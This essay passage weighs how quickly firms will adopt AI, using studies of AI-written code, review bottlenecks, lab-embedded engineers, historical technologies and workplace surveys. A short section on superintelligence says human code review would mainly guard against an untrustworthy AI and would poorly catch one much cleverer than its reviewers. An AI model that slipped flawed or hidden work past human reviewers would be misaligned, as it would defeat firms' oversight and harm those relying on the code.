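*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers adopted AI agents very quickly in the first half of 2025. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that by early 2026, Claude Code had signed more than 5 percent of new commits, or saved sets of changes, in public projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Demirer and colleagues think this is an undercount, because developers often submit AI's work under their own names.

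A large share of AI-written code doesn't imply a large gain in output. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29 percent of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States but has raised output by only 3.6 percent. A programmer gains little when AI writes something she could have written in five minutes, especially if she then spends four minutes checking it. AI laboratories' reports of how much of their own code AI writes don't show how much output has risen either, and outsiders can't verify them.

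### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer completed with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (latest version November 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues who had not started as a control group.

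The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The order itself was followed by a rise of only about 10 percent. Output rose by about another 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as she used it more. Even with the order and no limit on spending on AI tools, developers evidently still needed months of practice.

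The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so engineers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. How much of the increase AI caused is less certain. The main estimate is a factor of 1.46, and different statistical methods put the average effect of starting to use AI between 14 and 42 percent.

Reviewers then became the bottleneck. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests written by AI also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval.

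The company responded by relying less on human review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Because there were so many more pull requests, people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before, though they often approved them without comment.

This is evidence that human approval is not a fixed delay. The company's output could not have grown so quickly under its old standard of review. It lowered the standard within ten months, and the share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. However, a security flaw may go unnoticed for years, and the researchers had no data on defects or on how hard the code would be to maintain.

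The results for older code suggest that large firms would gain less. Using AI raised output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, too small a gain to distinguish from zero. Newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Either way, an insurer connecting AI to its records will mostly be working with old code. The researchers consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI.

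### From code to software that people use

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been equally active a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. They looked at three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

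The gain shrinks at each step from writing code to releasing a product:

| Output | With autocomplete | With all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Longer-winded code probably explains part of the huge increase in lines, but it can't explain why commits rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues think the reason is that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces x times as much and human effort stays the same, the values that best fit their autocomplete results imply that the next stage produces

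(0.75·x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. With 3.3 times as many lines of code, this gives 1.5 times as many files, which matches the table. With unlimited code, it gives about 1.6 times as many files. After four more stages, unlimited code would produce only about 9 percent more releases. As with Amdahl's law, the human steps set the limit.

However, the formula assumes that AI only writes code. Agents had much larger effects on files, commits and pull requests than it predicts, apparently because they also did some of the work at those later stages. A superintelligence could help at every stage, including review and release, so the 9 percent limit applies only to AI that just speeds up writing code.

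The release figures are also the weakest part of the study. Demirer and colleagues could measure a percentage change only for developers who had released something shortly before adopting AI, which excluded most of the sample. Of the three tools they tested separately, only Claude Code clearly increased releases, by 29 percent. They measured the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, too early to count a product that takes a year to build. Their data also excludes private projects, where firms do most of their integration work.

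More software doesn't guarantee more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time for more apps. A shortage of users matters less for software that a firm builds for itself, since an insurer, for example, can tell its staff to use a new claims system.

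### Better models or more practice

Adoption should speed up as AI improves if a better model raises output as soon as it is available. But if people first have to learn how to use it, that learning might delay the adoption of even superintelligent AI.

The company study gives some evidence that developers get more out of AI with practice. Their output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI and 1.99 times after nine months, and the heaviest users gained the most. But AI companies also released better models over the same period. The researchers tried to measure the effect of each release, then tested their method on a made-up release in August 2025. They got an effect as large as those of the real releases, so they concluded that they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of practice.

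Demirer and colleagues have stronger evidence that better models increase the gain. They followed developers who began using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The gain for this group levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete showed no such rise, and the model behind autocomplete had hardly changed. Autocomplete is simpler, though, so its users may have had less to gain from practice.

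If they are right, firms have less reason to wait for the next model. A developer who has set up Claude Code can get more out of it when the model improves, without setting it up again. A firm that had already connected AI to its records and given it permissions might be able to upgrade to a superintelligence almost as easily, if the firm was willing to trust it with more work.

### The people who install AI

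AI laboratories are hiring people to do the integration that Krueger expects AI to do itself. These people, called forward deployed engineers, work in a customer's offices to build AI into its operations. Palantir, a data analysis company, developed the practice in the 2000s. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate company for this work, with more than $4 billion of investment and about 150 engineers and specialists from Tomoro, a consulting firm it was buying. A second purchase brought the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

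Anthropic set up a similar company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to serve mid-sized businesses (Anthropic, *Building a new enterprise AI services company*, 2026). The company, now called Ode, had about 160 senior engineers by August, according to Parekh's *Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (2026). In November, Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers* reported an estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 800 such engineers, most of them hired within the previous year. The estimate is based on LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions because neither laboratory publishes a number.

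OpenAI says a typical project begins with a study of where AI would be most valuable. The customer's managers then help choose a few procedures to change, and the engineers connect the models to the customer's data, tools and controls. These projects take from months to years, with one to five engineers on a team, according to Zhao Ying's *全力推动企业部署AI*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

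At that pace, the laboratories can't install AI everywhere themselves. If all 800 engineers worked in teams of three and each team finished a project every six months, they would complete about 530 projects a year. They would need almost four years to serve just the roughly 2,000 firms sponsored by the partners in OpenAI's venture, while more than a million businesses use OpenAI's products. Consulting firms can supply more people, but they also have to hire and train them.

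The hiring shows that AI can't yet integrate itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best access to their own models and wouldn't want to pay engineers if a model could replace them. But at least one customer seems to have mainly needed expertise, which a superintelligence could supply. The Spanish bank BBVA had worked for months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk, but the tool's accuracy was still below 60 percent. According to Zhao, an OpenAI engineer showed the bank a better design, which included AI agents that checked other agents' work, and accuracy rose to 80 percent.

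The laboratories are also paying engineers to speed up integration, rather than leaving customers to work it out themselves, because they are competing for contracts and want revenue soon. The engineers may make later projects faster too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* reports that Palantir's engineers eventually turned what they built for individual customers into components that others could reuse.

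Some of the engineers' work may still require people even if AI gets much better. A manager about to change how 500 people work may want to discuss it with a person, and to have someone to blame if it goes badly. If she is mostly paying for that, a better model will save her less than you would expect from the amount of programming in the project.

### What superintelligence would change

A superintelligence could almost certainly translate old programs at least as quickly as in the Bun rewrite. It could also do more where tests are missing, by working out from old records what a program is supposed to do. Someone would still have to settle cases where the records are wrong. For example, if an insurer's claims system has underpaid some customers for ten years, the insurer has to decide whether the new system should repeat the mistake.

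The review bottleneck would only partly apply to a superintelligence. People check AI's code for errors they can find, but a superintelligence would make fewer errors than its human reviewers and find more of them. Human review would then mainly protect a firm against an AI that was untrustworthy rather than incompetent. The firm might reasonably keep some human review for that reason, but reading every line would be a poor way to catch an AI much cleverer than the reader.

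Other fields lack some of the features that make programming easy to check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, often within minutes, and a developer can undo a bad change. A firm may not know for years whether a new pricing policy drove customers away, and it can't easily undo a damaging conversation with a client. Much of the necessary knowledge may also be tacit. Even a superintelligence would need a year to see how a one-year contract turns out. The 33-fold gain with Bun is therefore a poor guide to how much faster AI could reorganise a sales department.

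### How to recognise self-accelerating adoption

AI would be speeding up its own adoption if each new generation took less time to install than the one before, for similar customers and similar jobs. Suppose an installation takes 12 months, with 8 spent on technical work and 4 on meetings, training and approval. If each generation halved only the technical work, the next three would take 8, 6 and 5 months, and installation could never take less than 4. If each generation halved everything, they would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The two patterns would be easy to distinguish after three generations.

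One way to measure whether AI is speeding up its own adoption is to track the hours of human work needed to install it for the same task, such as processing car insurance claims, at firms of about the same size. This would be a better measure than the number of engineers that laboratories hire. If each installation needed half as many engineers but four times as many firms wanted one, laboratories would have to employ twice as many engineers. Average installation times could also mislead, because engineers may take on harder projects as the models improve.

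It would also help to know what people spend those hours on. If programming hours fell with each generation while meeting hours stayed the same, that would support Amodei's view. If both fell, Krueger's view would look much stronger, particularly if customers were still using the system a year later and had given it more of their work.

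## What past technologies show about the causes of slow adoption

The long transitions Crawford describes are a reason to expect slow adoption of superintelligence only if their causes would still apply. Firms may have left profitable machines unused because reorganising was too hard. Or the machines may not have been profitable yet, in which case firms were right to wait.

If firms were slow to adopt past technologies usually because adoption was not yet profitable, superintelligence should spread quickly, since it would soon be profitable for a great deal of office work. But if firms often ignored technologies that would have been profitable, the larger profits from superintelligence might not speed up adoption much. The two explanations overlap because a technology has to earn back the cost of reorganising the firm as well as its purchase price.

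### Hybrid corn

The best evidence that profit determines how fast people adopt a technology comes from hybrid corn in the United States. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrids in each state and in smaller districts. The curves summarized the differences between places by when farmers started planting hybrids, how fast they switched, and what share of their corn land they eventually planted with them.

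Hybrid corn yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so it added the most bushels where yields were already high. A 15 percent improvement added 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yielded 50, but only 3 on land that yielded 20. Griliches showed that farmers switched fastest in Iowa and the areas around it, where yields were high, and slowest in parts of the South, where they were low. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 percent of the land because they weren't profitable on the rest.

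Profit also influenced when farmers could start planting hybrid corn. Seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most seed, so hybrids reached 10 percent of the corn land in parts of Iowa in 1936 but did not reach that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia until after 1948.

A larger gain is a stronger reason to switch and is easier to notice. The number of trial fields a farmer needs to tell a real improvement from luck falls with the square of the improvement. If luck affects both farmers' yields equally, one who gains 3 bushels needs about six times as many trials as one who gains 7.5, since (7.5/3)² is 6.25. Similarly, a firm might need a year of testing to tell whether an AI was 2 percent better than its staff, but it would notice within a month if the AI did the work at a tenth of the cost.

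Hybrid corn is a favourable case for this explanation, though. Unlike an insurer with 5,000 employees, a farmer who owned his land chose the seed, planted it and kept the profit himself, and he didn't have to change much else. Griliches also admitted that poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of profit from that of income or education.

### Tractors

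American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Many economists thought farmers were too slow to replace them with tractors. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. They built a model in which farmers could rent any machine and always chose the most profitable way to work, using real wages, prices and interest rates from 1910 to 1960. The number of tractors in the model closely followed the real number, even though the model left out ignorance, stubbornness and lack of credit.

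Tractors spread slowly at first because early tractors were poor and farm labour was cheap. The quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while its price rose only modestly. Horses required more labour than tractors, so farmers had less reason to replace them while wages were low. Farm wages stayed flat until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. The model predicts that if wages had stayed at their 1910 level, farmers would have had about 30 percent fewer tractors in the late 1950s.

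Manuelli and Seshadri's model shows that adoption can be slow without any organisational obstacle, but it doesn't rule out such obstacles in the case of tractors. They chose some of the model's values to match the data for 1910 and 1960. They also averaged prices over five years, which they say partly makes up for leaving out the cost of adjusting. The fit also depends on assuming that tractors are a very good substitute for horses. Under a common alternative assumption, the model predicts far too few tractors.

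Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* also attributes much of the delay in tractor adoption to the tractor itself. Early tractors spread quickly in the few jobs they suited, but they spread to other jobs only after engineers made them more versatile. A superintelligence would be versatile from the start, so it would avoid this kind of delay.

Falling wages could still delay adoption, as they may have with tractors in the early 1930s. But to compete with an AI that cost a tenth as much, clerks would have to take a much larger pay cut than farm workers did.

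### Electric motors

Factory electrification is the usual example of a technology that people had to reorganise around. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used it to explain why productivity was growing so slowly at a time of rapid progress in electronics. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, give the horsepower of the motors and engines in American factories, from which one can calculate how much of the machinery ran on electricity:

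| Year | Electric share of factory horsepower |
|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1904 | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | 39% |
| 1919 | 55% |
| 1925 | 73% |
| 1929 | 82% |

At that pace, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 30 years, nearly the same as for canals. The rise also began long after the first public power stations opened in the early 1880s.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how factories replaced this system in stages. They first used a large electric motor to turn the same shaft, then gave each group of machines a smaller motor and a shorter shaft, and finally gave every machine its own motor. Electricity saved only a little energy, but factories gained more from reorganising, since machines no longer had to stand where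 a shaft could reach them.

This gain came late. *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that American manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year after 1919. Assembly lines also spread in the 1920s, so electricity may not explain all of the increase, but the timing fits the idea that factories first bought motors and only later learned how to use them well.

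Factory owners may have had a sound financial reason to take this long. If a new electric factory cost $100,000 and saved $8,000 a year, an owner with a working steam factory would need more than twelve years to recover the money, so he would do better to wait until the old building wore out. A rival who had to build a factory anyway might pay only $10,000 extra for the electric design and would recover that in 15 months. So part of the delay that people blame on slow organisations came from owners waiting until replacing their factories made financial sense.

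Most offices have nothing as expensive to replace as a factory full of shafts. Their nearest equivalent is old software, and the Bun rewrite suggests AI can replace at least some of it quickly.

### Why productivity can fall at first

A technology often needs spending on training, redesign and other equipment before it pays off, so it can look like a failure in its early years. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. They applied it to general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, such as electricity and computing. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains that, under the J-curve, the need for intangible investment delays measured gains but can lead to a take-off years later.

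Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who handle 100,000 claims a year. It takes ten of them off claims for two years to redesign the work around a new system. The other 90 handle 90,000 claims a year, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the ten are making something valuable that the statistics don't count. When they return, the 100 employees can handle 130,000 claims a year with the new system.

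If AI did nine tenths of the redesign, only one employee would have to leave her usual work. Claims would fall to 99,000 instead of 90,000, so the dip would almost disappear. The J-curve is therefore a much weaker reason to expect slow adoption of an AI that does its own integration work.

It is also hard to use as a forecast. A useless technology would cause the same dip, so a firm two years into a disappointing project can't tell from its productivity alone whether a gain is coming.

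### AT&T's telephone operators

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. He reportedly did so because the local operator, who was married to a competitor, was redirecting his calls. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones only in 1919. Dial service covered 32 percent of its system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the last manual exchange, on an island off California, stayed open until 1978.

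AT&T was slow to automate even though it had plenty of capital, made its own equipment, and by the 1920s employed more people than any other American company, over half of them operators. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that it was slow partly because connecting calls affected nearly everything else it did.

A caller in a large city used to ask the operator for an exchange by name, followed by four digits. Nobody could dial a name until AT&T thought of putting letters next to the numbers on the dial. The company also had to issue new telephones and directories, find other ways to record calls for billing, and teach the public to dial. Some exchanges needed new buildings, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

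Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might change everything or nothing. Each activity in the firm, such as billing, needs its own task and also a task that all the activities share, such as connecting calls. The cost of one activity is

g = 1 − ½α(γ0 + γi) − β·[γ0 = γi]

γ0 is 1 if the firm has automated the shared task and 0 otherwise, and γi is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating both tasks saves α. The term in square brackets is 1 when the two tasks use the same technology and 0 otherwise, so β is the benefit of having them match.

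If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, an activity costs 0.85 when people do both tasks. Automating only the shared task raises the cost to 0.90, because the two tasks no longer match. Automating both lowers it to 0.65, but the firm then has to pay for automating every activity. More generally, automating the shared task alone can't save money if β is greater than α/2.

A superintelligence could change this calculation by making automation cheap enough for the firm to automate every activity at once. It could also make β much smaller by working with the firm's existing forms, files and telephones, so the firm could automate one task at a time without a loss.

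Organisation explains only part of AT&T's delay, because for most of the first three decades automatic switches offered the company no clear saving. It tested them in the early 1900s and found that they saved little and gave no better service than operators. It did not start recommending them for large cities until 1917, when its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators there.

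The delay over the next sixty years had much to do with the size of towns. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's data had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of smaller places. Among Q subscribers there are Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion. If the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections, a city with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating. This probably overstates the difference, because between 1902 and 1937 the number of telephones rose tenfold but the number of calls only sixfold. Still, the larger savings in big cities help to explain why the last exchange to automate served an island of about 2,000 people.

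The evidence about size is stronger because it comes from nearly 3,000 cities, while the evidence about organisation comes mostly from company documents and changes in staffing. When a town switched to dialling, the number of operators fell by nearly half, and the number of clerks, mechanics and managers rose. These changes show that AT&T had to reorganise, but not how many years this delayed adoption.

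AT&T also faced little competition, and a rival might have pushed it to adopt the technology faster. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, because rivals would have split the market and left each company with fewer customers to pay for the new equipment. They cite a study in which cement plants with more competitors were less likely to buy fuel-efficient kilns. This weakens the argument that competition forces adoption, but mainly for technologies that are expensive to install. Even a small firm could afford to adopt AI if the AI did most of the integration.

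### Football makers in Pakistan

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that firms can ignore a profitable technology. It reports an experiment in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes about 30 million footballs a year. The researchers had invented a metal die for cutting the ball's pentagons out of sheets of artificial leather, so they knew how much it could save firms. The die fitted the pentagons closer together, which reduced a firm's total costs by about 1 percent. This was a useful saving because the average profit margin was only 8 percent.

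In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random and expected them to adopt it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. When the researchers asked the others why, the most common answer was that their workers resisted it.

The cutters had good reason to resist the new die. More than 90 percent of the firms paid purely by the piece, and the die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so they would earn less per hour while the owner saved leather. Some cutters therefore told the owner that the die didn't work well. One large firm that paid its workers a monthly salary with a bonus bought 40 of the dies, although it had not received a free one.

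The researchers then tried changing the workers' incentives. They randomly divided the firms that had received the die into two groups. In one group, they offered a cutter $150 and a printer $120, about a month's earnings for each, if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the new method. The other group only got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms in the payment group had adopted it, and none in the other group had.

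These are small numbers, but if the payments had made no difference, the chance that all five adopters would be in the group with payments would be only about 2 percent. The typical firm stood to save about $413 a month, so even if it had paid for both bonuses and a $300 die itself, it would have recovered the money in about six weeks.

Griliches predicted in 1960 that when farmers seemed to ignore a profitable technology, a closer look would show that it was less profitable than it seemed. In Sialkot, the die was profitable for the owners but not for the workers who had to use it. Competition did not solve the problem, although the firms sold nearly all their footballs in export markets that seem to have been quite competitive. A saving of 1 percent may have been too small for the owners to investigate their workers' claims, and they would presumably have looked harder at a saving of 50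 percent.

### Paying people to cooperate

A superintelligence could solve the football makers' information problem by measuring how much leather the die saved and telling the owner, who would no longer have to rely on the cutter's word. It could also suggest a better way to pay the cutter, which the owner might not have thought of, but the superintelligence would not by itself make the cutter better off.

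The conflict would be worse with AI that replaces people. The new die hardly threatened the cutters' jobs, and a month's earnings were enough to win some of them over. A claims handler who helps an AI learn her job may lose it, so she would want far more. In the earlier example of a $100,000 job that an AI could do for $10,000, the firm recovered a $30,000 switching cost in four months. Paying the employee a year's salary as well would extend that to about 17 months. Most firms would still find that a good investment, so the cost of winning employees over is unlikely to delay adoption by decades.

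The employee would also have to believe the firm would pay. In Sialkot, the money came from outside researchers, who had no reason to cheat the workers. An employer could promise a payment and then not pay once the AI had learned the job. A written contract would help, but firms and unions may need months to negotiate one.

A firm could also avoid the problem by not asking its employees for help. If a superintelligence could learn a job from the firm's records, the people who did the job would have less power to obstruct adoption. Managers who controlled access to those records could still obstruct it, and in many firms their jobs would be at risk too.

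### Whether adoption has become faster

Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies reached countries sooner after their invention than older ones had. This is only modest evidence that organisations now change faster, because a technology may also arrive sooner due to better transport, more foreign investment, or higher wages that make labour-saving machines worth buying. AI can reach most countries over the internet on the day of its release, so almost all of the delay in adopting it would come after it arrives.

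The time a technology takes to spread from its early users to almost everybody is more informative. Manuelli and Seshadri collect several estimates of how long earlier technologies took to go from 10 to 90 percent:

| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Steam locomotives | 54 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 |
| High-pressure coal power units | More than 25 |
| Basic oxygen steel furnaces | More than 20 |
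| Hybrid corn | 4 to 12 |

A study of 21 innovations found that adoption took 15 years, and a study of 265 found that it usually took between 15 and 30. Diesel spread about twice as fast as steam had. But oxygen furnaces, which came into use after the Second World War, took longer to spread than hybrid corn did in the 1930s and 1940s, so these cases don't show a steady trend towards faster adoption.

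The speed of adoption seems to depend more on how long the old equipment lasts than on the decade in which the new technology arrived. Farmers buy seed every year, so switching to hybrid seed didn't mean throwing anything away. A locomotive or a furnace can last for decades, and its owner has little reason to scrap it early. In this respect, an AI subscription is more like seed, because a firm doesn't have to scrap expensive equipment to try it.

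Feigenbaum and Gross note that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the middle of the twentieth century without much change to how doctors worked. They also describe technologies that seemed simple but needed many other changes. Barcode scanners read prices faster than a cashier could type them, but shops also needed stock-control software and suppliers who printed the codes on their packaging. When the American tax authority began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to review its whole organisation.

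### A technology that can do the job itself

People who expect fast adoption can object that none of these technologies could act as a worker, for example by redesigning a factory to use motors or persuading a farmer to buy a tractor. Byrnes similarly compares AGI to a skilled immigrant rather than a machine.

AT&T's history partly supports this objection. The automatic switch did only one of the operator's tasks, so AT&T had to find other ways to do the rest. A machine that could listen to callers, plug in the right wire, record the length of the call and help people who had the wrong number would have needed no dials or new directories, and the public wouldn't have had to learn anything. Most of the changes that Feigenbaum and Gross list were necessary because the switch was much less versatile than an operator.

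One reply is that AT&T would still have had to deal with everyone who lost out from automation. Newspapers reported the operators' job losses, and Congress held hearings at which the company's executives faced union representatives. A more versatile machine would have replaced more operators and might have caused more opposition. But the opposition AT&T did face didn't stop it from automating, and there is little sign that it caused much of the ninety-year delay.

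Another reply is that employers don't always rush to hire cheaper workers, even capable ones. American firms have been able to hire skilled programmers in India at much lower salaries for decades, yet they still employ many programmers at home. This may be a closer precedent than any machine, because Indian programmers can clearly do the job. However, good programmers are scarce in India too, and distance and time zones make it harder to work together. AI would have neither limitation if there were enough computing power to run it.

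So the objection is a good reason not to treat the electric motor's 30 years or the telephone switch's 90 years as a forecast. It is less convincing against the football experiment, where the die worked, was free and needed hardly any other changes. Most of the firms still didn't use it, because the people they relied on to use it expected to be worse off.

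## Whether today's uneven adoption reflects weak capability or slow organisations

The researchers in Sialkot knew that their die saved leather, so when most firms ignored it, they could look for the reason inside the firms. It is harder to say why people still use AI for so little of their work. Their organisations may be slow to change, or the AI may not be good enough yet.

### Many users, few hours

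The Real-Time Population Survey asks American adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter how they use generative AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 33 percent of employed adults used it for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024 and 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with the share rising in every quarter since the end of 2024. By contrast, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, which used data up to the autumn of 2025, described business adoption as stagnating and cited another survey in which use at work fell from 46 to 37 percent in three months.

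The same survey measures how much people use AI, and these figures are much lower. They come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*:

| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

If workers who used AI in the past week work average hours, they used it for about 16 percent of their working time, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week. That is about a tenth more than in 2024, while the number of such users grew by 39 percent, so most of the growth in hours came from new users. Experienced users may still have increased their use a lot if the new users started with very little.

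On a logistic curve, the rise in AI-assisted work from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of hours implies a growth rate, b, of about 0.26 a year. At that rate, AI would assist with half of all work hours in about ten years, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent would take 17 years, longer than cars took to replace horses. This rate describes the last two years but is a poor basis for a forecast, because nobody knows where the curve will level off and the models keep changing.

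AI use is also limited within jobs. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports a survey that asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks had an AI usage rate of 50 percent or more among the workers who did them.

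### Why surveys of firms disagree

Surveys give very different figures for how many American firms use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used it from December 2025 to early May 2026. A survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, conducted at about the same time, found that 78 percent of the American firms used it, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study.

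Part of the difference comes from how a survey counts small firms. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each don't, only 10 percent of firms use AI, but 91 percent of employees work for a firm that does. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the adoption rate in the Census Bureau's data from 18 to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

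Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services. An insurer that used AI only for advertising might have answered no. The Bureau now asks about use in any business function. EIG, an American research group, shows that the gap between the two measures is large in some industries, so comparing figures from before and after the change exaggerates growth. The Bureau also asks only about the past two weeks, and managers may not know whether their staff use AI. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, but only 18 percent of firms said they used it in a business function.

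Neither survey is a perfect sample. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10 percent of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted replied, although that was still about 117,000 businesses.

The surveys differ much less on how deeply firms use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms that use AI do so in no more than three business functions, and 66 percent use it solely to help people with their tasks. Only 2 percent of firms cut jobs because of it.

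### Little effect on profits

Large companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 40 percent of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion said their company was scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent, although 80 percent said it made them personally more productive.

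Tinkoff and colleagues think organisations' ability to absorb change increasingly limits AI adoption. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the companies that gained most from AI had fundamentally redesigned their procedures, compared with a quarter of the others. However, only 92 respondents came from the companies that gained most, and a company may redesign its procedures because AI works well in its business. McKinsey also has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells advice on reorganising companies.

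The effect on profits may be small simply because AI saves little time. If AI saves 2.2 percent of work hours and wages make up half of a firm's costs, the firm could cut its costs by at most 1.1 percent, and only if it stopped paying for every hour saved. In practice, workers keep some of the time. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 28 percent of small-business workers in one survey used the saved time to avoid overtime or extra hours, and 23 percent used it for breaks or personal tasks. A gain this small could easily go unnoticed among a company's other costs.

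### What low revenue can show

In December 2025, Patel wrote that if AI had reached the level of AGI, people would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, since knowledge workers earn tens of trillions. He put the laboratories' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of those earnings and inferred that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

Patel probably overstated the gap between the laboratories' revenue and the world's wage bill. Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year at around that time, roughly a thousandth of the $50 trillion wage bill, though that figure may include companies other than the laboratories. Sales have grown quickly since then, judging by the run rates reported for OpenAI and Anthropic. These are unaudited, and a run rate is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. But even $500 billion would be only 1 percent of the wage bill. Patel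 himself predicted that the laboratories would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

Inferring weak capability from low revenue assumes that firms would quickly buy an AI that could do the work, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. If a highly capable AI had gone on sale last month and firms needed ten years to adopt it, its revenue would also be low today. Low revenue is evidence that AI is not both highly capable and quickly adopted, but it doesn't show which of the two is missing.

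The laboratories' spending on training is better evidence for Patel's view, because they decide on it themselves and slow customers can't explain it. They pay for exercises that teach models specific skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program before they start a job, so Patel concludes that the laboratories don't expect their models to learn on the job any time soon. An objection is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it at every firm. Patel accepts this for common tools but not for skills particular to one workplace, such as reading the biologist's slides.

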